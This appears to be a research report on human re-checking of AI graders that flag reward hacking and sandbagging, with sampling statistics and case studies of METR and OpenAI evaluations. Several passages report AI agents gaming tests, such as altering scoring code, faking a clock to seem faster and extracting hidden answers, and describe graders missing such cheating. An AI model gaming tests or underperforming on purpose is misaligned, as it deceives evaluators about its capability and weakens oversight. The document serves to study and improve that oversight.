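If two readers each catch 70% of misses and make independent mistakes, at least one of them will catch 91%, but the developer gets this benefit only by investigating every transcript that either reader objects to. A majority vote among three readers catches 78% and takes 50% more reading. Investigating every objection also brings in more spurious misses, about six in 300 transcripts if each reader wrongly faults 1% of correct passes. A third person would have to settle about seven cases in all, which adds little to 100 hours of reading.

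The gain from a second reader is smaller if both readers overlook the same things, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite work in which missing a clearly visible letter once had little effect on the chance of missing it again. If so, a second look would recover most misses. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, for one combination of targets, 17.8% of displays shown twice produced an error both times, more than chance would predict. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect as inconclusive.

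*SalamahBench* (2026) shows how developers limit the work of human labelling. Having two people label the whole dataset would have taken 21,508 judgements, so they labelled only a sample of 500 items. They disagreed on the final label for 45 of these, and the project's advisor helped settle the disagreements.

**Planted items.** Planting violations is the only check in the table that measures sensitivity directly. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their measured sensitivity is 70%, but the true figure could be as low as 55%. Allowing for that uncertainty as well as the sampling error raises the bound after 300 clean passes from 1.42% to 2.2%. Planting 200 violations would take 33 hours of reading and lower the bound only to about 1.9%.

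Planted items also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues gave students 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which had a target, and added 50 searches with known targets and immediate feedback. With the added searches, students found more of the targets in the ordinary ones, with no clear rise in false alarms. Airport security uses a similar system, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

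In later experiments, though, the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If a developer plants only deletions, reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but not deception, so the measured sensitivity would be too high for other kinds of target. Real misses from earlier batches are probably the best items to plant, because a grader has already overlooked them.

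Epping and colleagues tested two other uses of known items with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Showing participants known cells of which half were cancerous reduced misses but increased false alarms. They also asked some participants for a probability instead of yes or no, and used the known cells to correct for systematic underestimation. When only 20% of the known cells were cancerous, groups of nine missed 28% of cancerous cells with yes-or-no answers and about 9% with corrected probabilities. They had to correct the group average as well, because correcting each person's answers separately increased that person's misses.

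Google recommends that a lone expert re-label a random 10% of items a week later, and that teams aim for a kappa of at least 0.61. Repeating the labels takes little effort, but 30 random passes from the running example would probably contain no misses, so the check would mostly test whether the reviewer labels harmless transcripts consistently. Including flagged transcripts would make it more useful.

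A reviewer who gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), an LLM judge scored each of 300 responses three times. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them, yet its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average human score.

### Reviewers who rely on AI summaries

Ten minutes per transcript is optimistic for long agent runs, so developers will be tempted to give reviewers an AI-written summary or highlights of the passages that seem important. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot find a violation it leaves out. If summaries omit the violation in half of the grader's misses, that reviewer's sensitivity is at most 50%, however skilled they are, and the bound after 300 clean passes rises to at least 1.99%.

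Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI-supported readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and the AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. This is good evidence that AI assistance can help people find things, so it would be unreasonable to insist that reviewers always work without it.

But the Swedish result is an average over all cancers, whereas an AI has already missed every violation left among the passes. The British study measured performance on the equivalent cases, cancers the software had missed, and found that sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. An AI assistant that fails in different ways from the grader could still be useful, but the developer has to show this on violations the grader is known to have missed.

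Agreement between reviewers can't show whether the material they were given biased them all. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five workers agreed with GPT-4's tags 8% of the time when working unaided and 38% of the time when the software highlighted the suggested tags in advance. If five reviewers read the same faulty summary, their agreement comes partly from the summary.

It is better for reviewers to read the full transcript and record a verdict before they see the AI's highlights. They can then revise their verdict, but the developer keeps both versions. The first is independent of the AI, and the second may reflect something the reviewer originally missed. This procedure saves no reading time. If reviewers can't read everything and have to rely on summaries, the developer can have people read a random part of the sample in full, and can plant violations to measure how many the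 summaries leave out.

### When the grader is more accurate than the reviewers

Sampled review assumes that the human reviewer's verdict is better than the grader's, which may be false. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with ordinary resources had a median score of 74%, those who could also consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If such physicians re-checked the model's diagnoses, many of their objections would be mistaken.

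The grader can be right in most disagreements without being better than the reviewers overall. In the running example, reviewers who miss 30% of violations and wrongly fault 1% of correct passes are wrong about three times out of four when they object to a "pass", because nearly all passes are correct. A raw count of disagreements would therefore mostly count the reviewers' errors.

The best reply is that the reference can be an adjudicated verdict instead of a reviewer's first impression. In *adjudication*, a more qualified person or panel settles each disagreement, with more time and better evidence. For example, the adjudicator might examine the project's files to see whether the agent deleted a branch. Checking a specific allegation is usually much easier than finding the violation in the first place, so an expert who would have missed the deletion in a long transcript can still confirm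 it. Adjudication would remove most of the spurious misses. With 1,000 passes there would be about 14 disagreements, which at an hour each would take about 14 hours to adjudicate, compared with 167 for the original reading.

The adjudicator should see the arguments for both verdicts without being told which came from the grader. A confident, fluent explanation could still mislead an adjudicator who does not know its source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

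Adjudication also leaves the reviewers' sensitivity unchanged. If the grader and the reviewer both overlook a violation, they agree, and the transcript never reaches the adjudicator. Of the five misses expected in 1,000 passes, the reviewer would overlook one or two. The developer still has to divide the bound by an estimate of sensitivity, and getting that estimate requires planting violations or adding a second blind reader.

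Some questions may have no adjudicator who is clearly better than the grader. A laboratory test might settle whether an answer would help someone make a dangerous chemical, but there may be nobody willing to run one. If the dispute is about what counts as deception, the adjudicator is partly deciding what the rule means, and another qualified person could reasonably decide differently. The developer can then publish the violation count under both readings, so readers can see whether the safety claim depends on which one they accept.

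## What AI developers and evaluators report about their re-checks

A test report may mention that people reviewed an AI grader's output, but readers can't work out the grader's error rate from that alone. They also need to know how many items people reviewed, how the testers chose them, whether they included any the grader had passed, and how many verdicts were wrong.

The table gives these details for six checks from 2025 and 2026. Five are by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. Two come from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), and two from MALT (2025), its dataset of labelled transcripts. The sixth is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

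| What the software judged or edited | What people re-checked | Random draw? | Passes included? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | All 27 flags | No | None reported | 13 of 27 flags wrong |
| Deliberate underperformance in 51 transcripts from the same model | All 7 flags | No | None reported | All 7 flags wrong |
| Reasoning about cheating in 2,752 queries to OpenAI's o3 | The 15 highest-scoring and 10 others | Only the 10 | Up to 10 | No separate result for the 10 |
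| Problem behaviour in MALT's 10,919 runs | 2,690 runs | Not described | Yes | About 6% of labels wrong among the other 8,229 |
| Edits to the reasoning in MALT's runs | 100 runs | Not described | Not applicable | No wrong edits |
| Signs that models had seen a benchmark's answers | The examples printed in the post | No | None reported | None |

### Reading only the flags

AI agents sometimes cheat on tests, for example by altering the code that scores their work. METR checks for this cheating, also called *reward hacking*, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a grader built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs (single attempts at a task) for cheating and flagged 27. People read those 27 runs and confirmed cheating in 14, which METR then marked as failures.

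About half of the flags were correct, but METR reports no check of the 358 runs that the grader passed. METR had tested the grader on known cheating by other models, and the grader caught 95% of cases. At that rate, the 14 confirmed cases would imply fewer than one miss, but if the grader caught only 70% of this model's cheating, it missed about six cases. Known cases may also be easier to catch than unknown ones, because somebody has already noticed them.

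Reading a random sample of 100 of the 358 passes would have taken about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If none contained cheating, the 95% upper bound on missed cases among all 358 would have been nine, so the grader could still have missed up to 39% of the cheating. Reading all 358 would have taken about 60 hours, which is a lot for an evaluation that METR completed in two weeks.

The missing check probably did little harm here. METR's main result was the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Marking the 14 runs as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and METR says its conclusions would have been the same either way.

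METR was also arguing that the model was not capable enough to pose certain serious risks. A false alarm about cheating counts a real success as a failure, which makes the model look safer than it is. METR checked for this error by reading every flag. A missed case of cheating makes the model look more capable, which weakens METR's argument.

When a grader checks for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm because it hides what the model can do. METR ran a GPT-5 grader on 51 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. The grader flagged seven, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples. At that rate, it would have a 21% chance of missing a single real case among the 51 transcripts and a 4% chance of missing both if there were two.

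Those percentages apply to real sandbagging only if it is as easy to recognise as the artificial kind. METR says its artificial examples are often obvious and expects that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from individual transcripts. People read another 30 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in full, without relying on the grader, and found no sign of sandbagging, but METR draws no confident conclusion from such a small set.

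### Looking among the passes

In its study of cheating by o3, METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores on one group of tasks. It found cheating in three families of related tasks, so people read every o3 run in those families. They found far more examples, because many attempts at cheating had failed and left the scores unremarkable.

METR chose those families because they contained cheating, so the result can't be extended to other tasks. Looking for high scores didn't work on another group of tasks, where scores could not go above 1, and people read only the runs that a grader built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had flagged. METR reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of all its runs on these tasks, but says it may have missed some cheating.

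METR also compared the two search methods on a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grader found four cases of cheating and the high-score search found three, with two cases found by both. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. METR, however, concluded that it might be underestimating cheating significantly. Its caution seems right, since neither method would find a failed attempt that the grader did not recognise, and reading every o3 run in the three families had shown that failed attempts were common.

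One of METR's checks included a random sample of unflagged items. METR wrote a classifier to look for reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 queries with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating, but gave no separate result for the random 10. Even if none of those 10 involved cheating, up to 26% of the other queries, or about 700, could have.

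MALT, which METR built to test graders on transcripts with known labels, comes closest to giving a false omission rate. People reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 runs and judged 1,014 harmless. Most of the other reviewed runs contained bad behaviour because METR had instructed the model to misbehave. METR presumed the 8,229 unreviewed runs were harmless, and estimates that 6% of those labels, or roughly 500, are wrong.

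With about 1,000 reviewed runs, sampling error on a 6% rate would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. How METR chose the runs matters more. METR does not say it picked them at random, and it warns that, because of how it chose them, the frequency of each label is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is. The presumed-harmless label also came from a mix of keyword searches, checks for odd scores and AI classification, so the 6% is not the error rate of any one grader. METR sensibly reports its graders' accuracy only on the runs that people reviewed.

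METR also had an AI model edit the reasoning in these runs to remove signs that someone had told the agent to misbehave. People spot-checked 100 runs and found no wrong edits. If METR chose those runs at random, the upper bound on the share of runs with wrong edits is about 3%, or roughly 130 of the 4,426 runs with reasoning.

### How reading time affects the miss rate

METR estimates that its staff can handle graders that wrongly flag about 5% of harmless runs, so it reports how well graders perform at that rate. The best caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging in MALT. A more sensitive setting would catch more but give staff more false alarms to read, so the number of violations the grader misses depends partly on how much time staff have to read flags.

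In the running example, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 4,900 false alarms and 816 hours of reading. The example grader's rate is only 0.41%, but it misses 23.4% of violations. A developer who could read more flags might reduce misses simply by making the grader more sensitive.

Graders sometimes miss obvious cheating. In one run, an agent altered the clock so that its code appeared to run 1,000 times faster than it did. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and specifically reported that the agent had not tampered with timers. METR found that graders rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so reviewers who read only uncertain passes would have skipped this run.

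### When a report says only "manually reviewed"

OpenAI's post is about SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The company suspected that models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model labelled each response by how much it revealed, from "none" to "strong". For each strong example, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

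This design could produce up to 22,500 labels. OpenAI says people reviewed the strong examples that appear in the post. It does not say how many strong labels there were, how many of them people read, or whether they rejected any. Readers therefore cannot calculate what share of the strong labels were correct. They also cannot tell how often the judge missed a response that revealed an answer, because OpenAI reports no human check of the milder labels.

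This hardly matters for OpenAI's main claim that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions, because one well-checked example per model is enough to show that. The post includes examples in which models reproduced code changes or comments almost word for word.

OpenAI also says leaked answers were much rarer on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. That claim compares two rates, so it depends on the judge missing a similar share of cases on both benchmarks. OpenAI can't show this with a few striking examples and would need human labels from both benchmarks, including for responses the judge marked "none".

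### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The same post includes a much more thorough human check of a different grader, the test suite that SWE-bench Verified uses to determine whether a model's code is correct. This grader is ordinary software rather than an AI system, but it can still give wrong verdicts.

OpenAI audited 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were the reason leading scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they raised.

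They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited problems (82 of 138). In 49 problems, the tests required code details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit gives no rate for the other 362, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could in principle be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. There is no basis for applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are one reason a model might fail. The rate among the others is probably lower, but the audit doesn't show by how much.

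The choice of problems also limited the kinds of flaw that reviewers were likely to find. The audit excluded problems that o3 solved consistently, but a problem can look solved because its test is too lenient and accepts wrong solutions. The audit would therefore tend to miss lenient tests and find mostly those that reject correct solutions. METR's review of failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same bias. Its staff found seven faulty tasks, and removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failures.

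OpenAI's targeted sample still suited its question. If no model could fairly solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the leading score was already 80.9%. The benchmark therefore had little room left to distinguish better models, regardless of any flaws in the other 362 problems. OpenAI would have needed a random sample only to report how much of the whole benchmark was flawed. If reviewers had also examined 60 of the 362 at random and found no flaws, they could have put an upper bound of 98 on the number of flawed problems, or about 20% of the benchmark.

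When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The 82 flawed problems found in the later audit had all passed that review. The later reviewers had the advantage of starting with problems that a strong model kept failing, and they may have applied a stricter standard. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that three careful reviewers will catch nearly everything.

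### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
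|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, treating cheating as success had increased the estimate by a factor of only about 1.4. A few wrong verdicts about cheating could therefore have changed the estimate much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, especially on long tasks. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

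METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It does not report how it identified runs as cheating, how many it identified, or whether people reviewed them. It also gives no error rate for the classification. Outside readers therefore can't calculate how much the 11.3-hour figure would change if some verdicts were wrong.

If METR had marked legitimate successes as cheating, the 11.3-hour estimate would understate what the model can do, while missed cheating would make it too high. The first error would be the greater concern for a claim that the model is not dangerously capable. A useful re-check would include both runs judged to be cheating and runs judged legitimate, with particular attention to successful runs on the longest tasks.

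Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. In its earlier work on o3, METR described a task in which agents often tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but said it was unclear whether they were really cheating. It also warned that recognising cheating sometimes requires knowing the task and reading the code carefully, and that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews in future.

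Even if human re-checks corrected every verdict, METR would still have to decide how to score the runs with cheating, and therefore which row of the table to use. A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task fairly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it.

METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions in response.

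### What official guidance asks for

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for human re-checks of a "representative sample", both for LLM judges and for AI systems that scan transcripts for cheating or other behaviour. It does not set a sample size or an error rate that the sample should rule out, so a tester could call either 50 or 5,000 transcripts representative.

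The Network gives specific advice on how many items to use in other parts of testing, but not in human re-checks. When testers adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the test items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. To choose the number of test items, it recommends *power analysis*, which calculates how many testers need to detect a difference of a given size.

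The guidance does include steps that would make sampled review easier. The Network tells testers to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the settings that produced them. Without those logs, nobody could sample the judge's verdicts later. The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct an AI grader's average, but leaves the number of labels to the tester.

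The document mostly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore does not cover the batch in the running example, which records how often a model breaks a rule. The Network says that many of the document's practices also apply to agent tests, but refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems those tests raise.

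American guidance is also at an early stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In its work on cheating, NIST also says the field still needs to develop practices to ensure that AI transcript review is reliable.

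NIST expects testers to keep combining AI review with manual inspection, for example by using AI tools to decide which transcripts people should read first. Testers would still need a random sample to estimate what those tools missed.

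## Acting on the sample, and what it licenses for later batches

After reviewers finish a sample, the developer has to decide whether to rely on the grader's verdicts for the whole batch. Manufacturers make similar decisions about deliveries of parts using *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector draws a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole delivery based on the number of defects in the sample. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets for the American military in the Second World War, where testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

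Accepting a batch of verdicts does not establish that the grader is reliable. A batch might pass because the grader is good, the transcripts were easy, or the sample happened to include few of the errors. NIST calls acceptance sampling plans "one-shot deals" and contrasts them with quality control, which follows a process over the long run. A military specification reproduced in *Inspection provisions* likewise rules out applying a sample's results to earlier or later quantities.

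### The risks of a wrong decision

A simple plan has two numbers, the sample size and the *acceptance number*, which is the most misses the sample can contain if the developer is to accept the batch. The plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance of acceptance at each possible error rate. These are points on the curves for three plans from the earlier table, all of which support a 1% upper bound:

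| False omission rate in the batch | Read 299, allow 0 misses | Read 473, allow 1 | Read 628, allow 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines the *consumer's risk* as the chance of accepting a bad batch and the *producer's risk* as the chance of rejecting a good one. People who rely on the safety report bear the consumer's risk, which is 5% under all three plans when the grader's false omission rate is 1%. The producer's risk falls as the sample grows. If the false omission rate is only 0.1%, the developer would reject the grader's batch 26% of the time with the smallest sample, 8% with the middle one and 3% with the largest.

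A plan that allows no misses can therefore reject the work of good graders. With 299 re-checks, the batch has at least a 95% chance of acceptance only if its 98,000 passes include about 17 misses or fewer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995), which reprints an international standard for isolated deliveries, warns that such plans reliably accept only perfect or nearly perfect lots. It recommends setting the limit to at least three times the error rate the buyer wants.

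A developer who takes a plan from a published table has to check which risk the table controls. The best-known tables, in ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, are based on the *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average defect rate that the buyer will tolerate over a series of deliveries, and their plans accept most deliveries at that rate. A single batch of verdicts needs a plan based on the *limiting quality* instead, a defect rate at which the plan is unlikely to accept the batch. The companion standard for isolated lots (ISO, 2020) usually keeps the chance of acceptance at that rate below 10%.

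Neither approach suits severe misses. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the forerunner of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, has no sampling plans for acceptance limits below 0.01%. The running example has about ten severe misses, and a 0.01% limit would allow about that many. The specification in *Inspection provisions* requires inspectors to check every item for critical defects.

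### What to do about a miss

The developer should correct every miss that the reviewers find, even in a batch that passes. The Bureau of Indian Standards has the same rule for defective goods. The developer should then look for the cause, which may not be the grader. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a drop in label quality can lead staff to investigate both the human raters and the judge.

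If the cause of the misses points to a particular kind of transcript, reviewers can re-check every transcript of that kind. Suppose most of the sampled misses are in conversations that switch language, and these conversations contain 290 of the batch's 490 misses. Reading all 10,000 of these conversations would take about 1,667 hours and recover the 290 misses. The developer could not then use the rest of the original sample to show that the remaining passes are clean. That part of the sample would look clean because the developer chose the re-checked group to include the sampled misses. Bounding the number of misses in the remaining passes requires a fresh random sample of them.

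Reading the whole batch removes the need for any bound, if the reviewers make no mistakes, but it takes more than 16,000 hours. If the developer does this after every rejection, the average number of passes that people read per batch is

n + (1 − P)(N − n)

where n is the sample size, N is the number of passes and P is the chance of acceptance. For a grader with a false omission rate of 0.1%, this averages about 4,260 hours per batch with the 299-pass plan, 1,410 hours with the 473-pass plan and 525 hours with the 628-pass plan. Spending 55 more hours on the initial sample saves thousands of hours of reading caused by false rejections.

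The other option is to repair the grader, rerun it on every transcript and draw a fresh sample from the transcripts it passes. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that changes to a judge's prompt can fix known failures while introducing errors in cases it previously handled well. Re-checking only the verdicts that changed could reveal those new errors, but it would not reveal misses that both versions share, so the developer has to sample from all the repaired grader's passes, including those that did not change.

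### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A developer who finds a miss in a sample may be tempted to draw another sample without changing anything. If 1% of the evaluator's passes are misses, each sample of 299 passes has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of getting at least one clean sample is 14% in three tries and over 50% in 14. The final sample is still random, so readers of a report that mentions only that sample could not tell that earlier ones contained misses.

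Counting only the last sample can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the first two samples contain four and three misses and the third contains none. The third sample alone gives an upper bound of 1%. All 897 passes, with their seven misses, give an upper bound of about 1.5%, before accounting for the developer's choice of when to stop.

*Comparability Procedures for Attributes Reinspection of Unreworked Lots* (DLA Troop Support, 2011) gives the rule American military food inspectors use when they reinspect goods that nobody has reworked. The original result stands unless the two defect counts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. If one inspection finds no defects, the other must find at least three before the results count as different. Under this rule, a batch with two misses in the first sample of the 473-pass plan and none in the second would stay rejected.

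The rule is less suitable when the counts differ. If the first count were three defects and the second were none, the rule would let the second result replace the first, on the assumption that the inspectors had done something differently. For a safety claim, the developer should find out what changed before discarding three misses.

### Designs that allow repeated looks

Some plans let the developer look at the results and then sample more. In a *double sampling* plan, the developer draws a second sample if the first is borderline, then bases the decision on both. The plan sets the limits for each stage beforehand so that the overall risk stays at the intended level.

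*Anytime-valid* methods go further and allow the developer to stop after any item. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain one such method as a series of bets. Suppose the developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the possibility that the false omission rate is 1% or more. Each correct pass multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each miss multiplies it by 0.1. At a true rate of 1%, the stake stays the same on average:

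0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

At any higher rate, the stake shrinks on average, and a 1939 result by Jean Ville guarantees that it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer accepts the batch if the stake reaches 20.

The stake reaches 20 after 332 passes with no misses, 587 with one or 842 with two. The fixed plans need 299, 473 and 628, so being free to continue requires some extra reading. But a grader with a rate of 0.1% is certain to be accepted eventually, after an average of about 445 passes or 74 hours. For the grader in the running example, whose rate is 0.5%, the stake tends to shrink and has only about an even chance of ever reaching 20. These figures assume that reviewers draw each pass from the whole batch, so the same pass can occasionally come up twice.

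In simulations for *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of up to 3,000 test runs. Every interval contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the 200 simulations. With an anytime-valid method, every interval did so in 99.5%, although the final intervals were wider on average.

The developer can also choose which items to read as the results come in, but reading very few of the judge's confident verdicts can increase the number of labels needed. Because these items are rarely sampled, any that the judge got wrong carries a large weight, so the method has to keep every bet small in case one turns up. Zhou and colleagues found that Neyman allocation needed more labels as judge accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own design avoids this by giving each item a minimum chance of selection in proportion to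 how far the judge's prediction could be too high.

### Combining batches

Suppose the developer tests the same model ten times, collects 98,000 passes each time, and reviewers find no misses in a random 299 from each batch. The 2,990 clean passes put an upper bound of 0.1% on the average false omission rate across the ten batches. This bound holds even if the grader performed differently on each batch, because reviewers sampled the same number of passes from each.

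The combined bound of 0.1% applies to the whole series, not to each batch. A rate of 0.1% across 980,000 passes allows 980 misses, and if all of them were in one batch, the rate there would be 1%. There would still have been a 5% chance of drawing a sample with no misses from that batch. The developer can therefore report a bound of 0.1% for the series, but only 1% for each batch.

Applying the result to an eleventh batch that nobody has sampled requires a further assumption, that nothing relevant has changed. Several kinds of change can break it:

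| What changes | What the developer can keep | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the transcripts, with the same tested model, scenarios and grader | The average for earlier batches | Sample the new batch, or justify assuming that conditions are stable |
| The grader's model or prompt | Human judgements of old transcripts, if nobody used them to choose or adjust the new grader | Sample the new grader's passes |
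| The wording of the rule | The transcripts | Judge them again under the new wording |
| The tested model | The rule and the review procedure | Sample the new model's transcripts |

Even a minor update to the grader can change its verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of proposals and changed nothing else. Of the proposals selected as the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that newer models do not uniformly make a judge more reliable, so the developer can't assume that an upgrade lowers the miss rate.

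A grader's error rate can change when the tested model changes, even if the grader stays the same, because the new model produces different transcripts. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges grading web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, though other differences between the runs may have contributed. In their own partly simulated test of four agents, correcting every agent's score with one shared set of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks for each agent, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

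Suppliers may also update a model without telling its users. To detect this, the developer can keep a fixed set of transcripts and run the grader on it before each batch. If many verdicts change, the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the grader from a change in the tested system. It simulated supplier updates by substituting a smaller model and by making the scoring prompt stricter. Stable verdicts on the fixed set do not show that the grader can handle new kinds of transcript.

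### Tightened and reduced inspection

Factories adjust the amount of inspection to a supplier's record. Under the Department of Defense rules, inspectors move to a stricter plan if they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, and return to the normal plan after accepting five in a row. If they reject five batches in total under the stricter plan, they stop accepting batches until the supplier has corrected the problem. They may reduce inspection after accepting ten batches in a row with few defects in the samples, if production is steady.

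A developer who allows no misses would rarely reach that point. With the 299-pass plan, a grader with a rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of ten acceptances in a row. That chance rises to 42% with the 473-pass plan and 77% with the 628-pass plan, which is another reason to start with a larger sample.

Reducing inspection makes sense only if the process that produced the good record is still running. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of ISO 2859-1, covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and applies separately to each producer or process. A grader that judges a different model every month is a poor fit for this standard, even if the grader's own settings never change.

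According to ISO, the scheme is also meant to encourage producers to maintain quality, through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejection. This pressure is weaker when an AI developer checks its own grader, because the company that would be hurt by a rejection also decides whether to reject.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that checks continuously instead. Each week, people judge about 300 explanations, with extra attention to newer catalogue items, where the judge is most likely to go wrong. If the judge's performance falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, staff adjust it, review the new rubric by hand and keep the old one in case they need to restore it. The company also adds each weekly sample to the data it uses to adjust the judge. This helps with maintenance, but a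 bound for the adjusted judge requires items that were not used to adjust it.

### Sampled review and qualification compared

| | Sampled review | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurring cost** | 50 to 105 hours per batch for the plans above | Low per batch, after a large initial cost |
| **Scope** | Error rates in the sampled batch | A stated use, under stated conditions |
| **Reuse** | Only with evidence that conditions are stable | Any batch within the stated use |
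| **Response to change** | Draw a new sample at the usual cost | Repeat some or all of the qualification |

Whether qualification or sampled review takes less work depends largely on how often the grader changes. Suppose qualification took 1,000 hours. At 105 hours per batch, sampled review would take as long after nine or ten batches. A developer who ran one batch a week and replaced the grader every two months would have to start qualifying again before saving any time. If the grader stayed the same for two years, qualification would take much less work, as long as its conditions still covered the models under test. Qualification also earns credit that verified output does not, as in the aviation rules.

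Sampled review and qualification can be combined. In 2026, ISO added a procedure that lets inspectors skip some deliveries, but only after both the producer and the product have qualified. A developer could follow the same order, testing a grader on known violations and on harmless variations in wording and format before using it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) introduces an open-source library that generates tests of this kind for people to accept, edit or reject. After testing, the developer would keep the same version of the grader and have people review 628 of its pass verdicts from each of the first ten batches.

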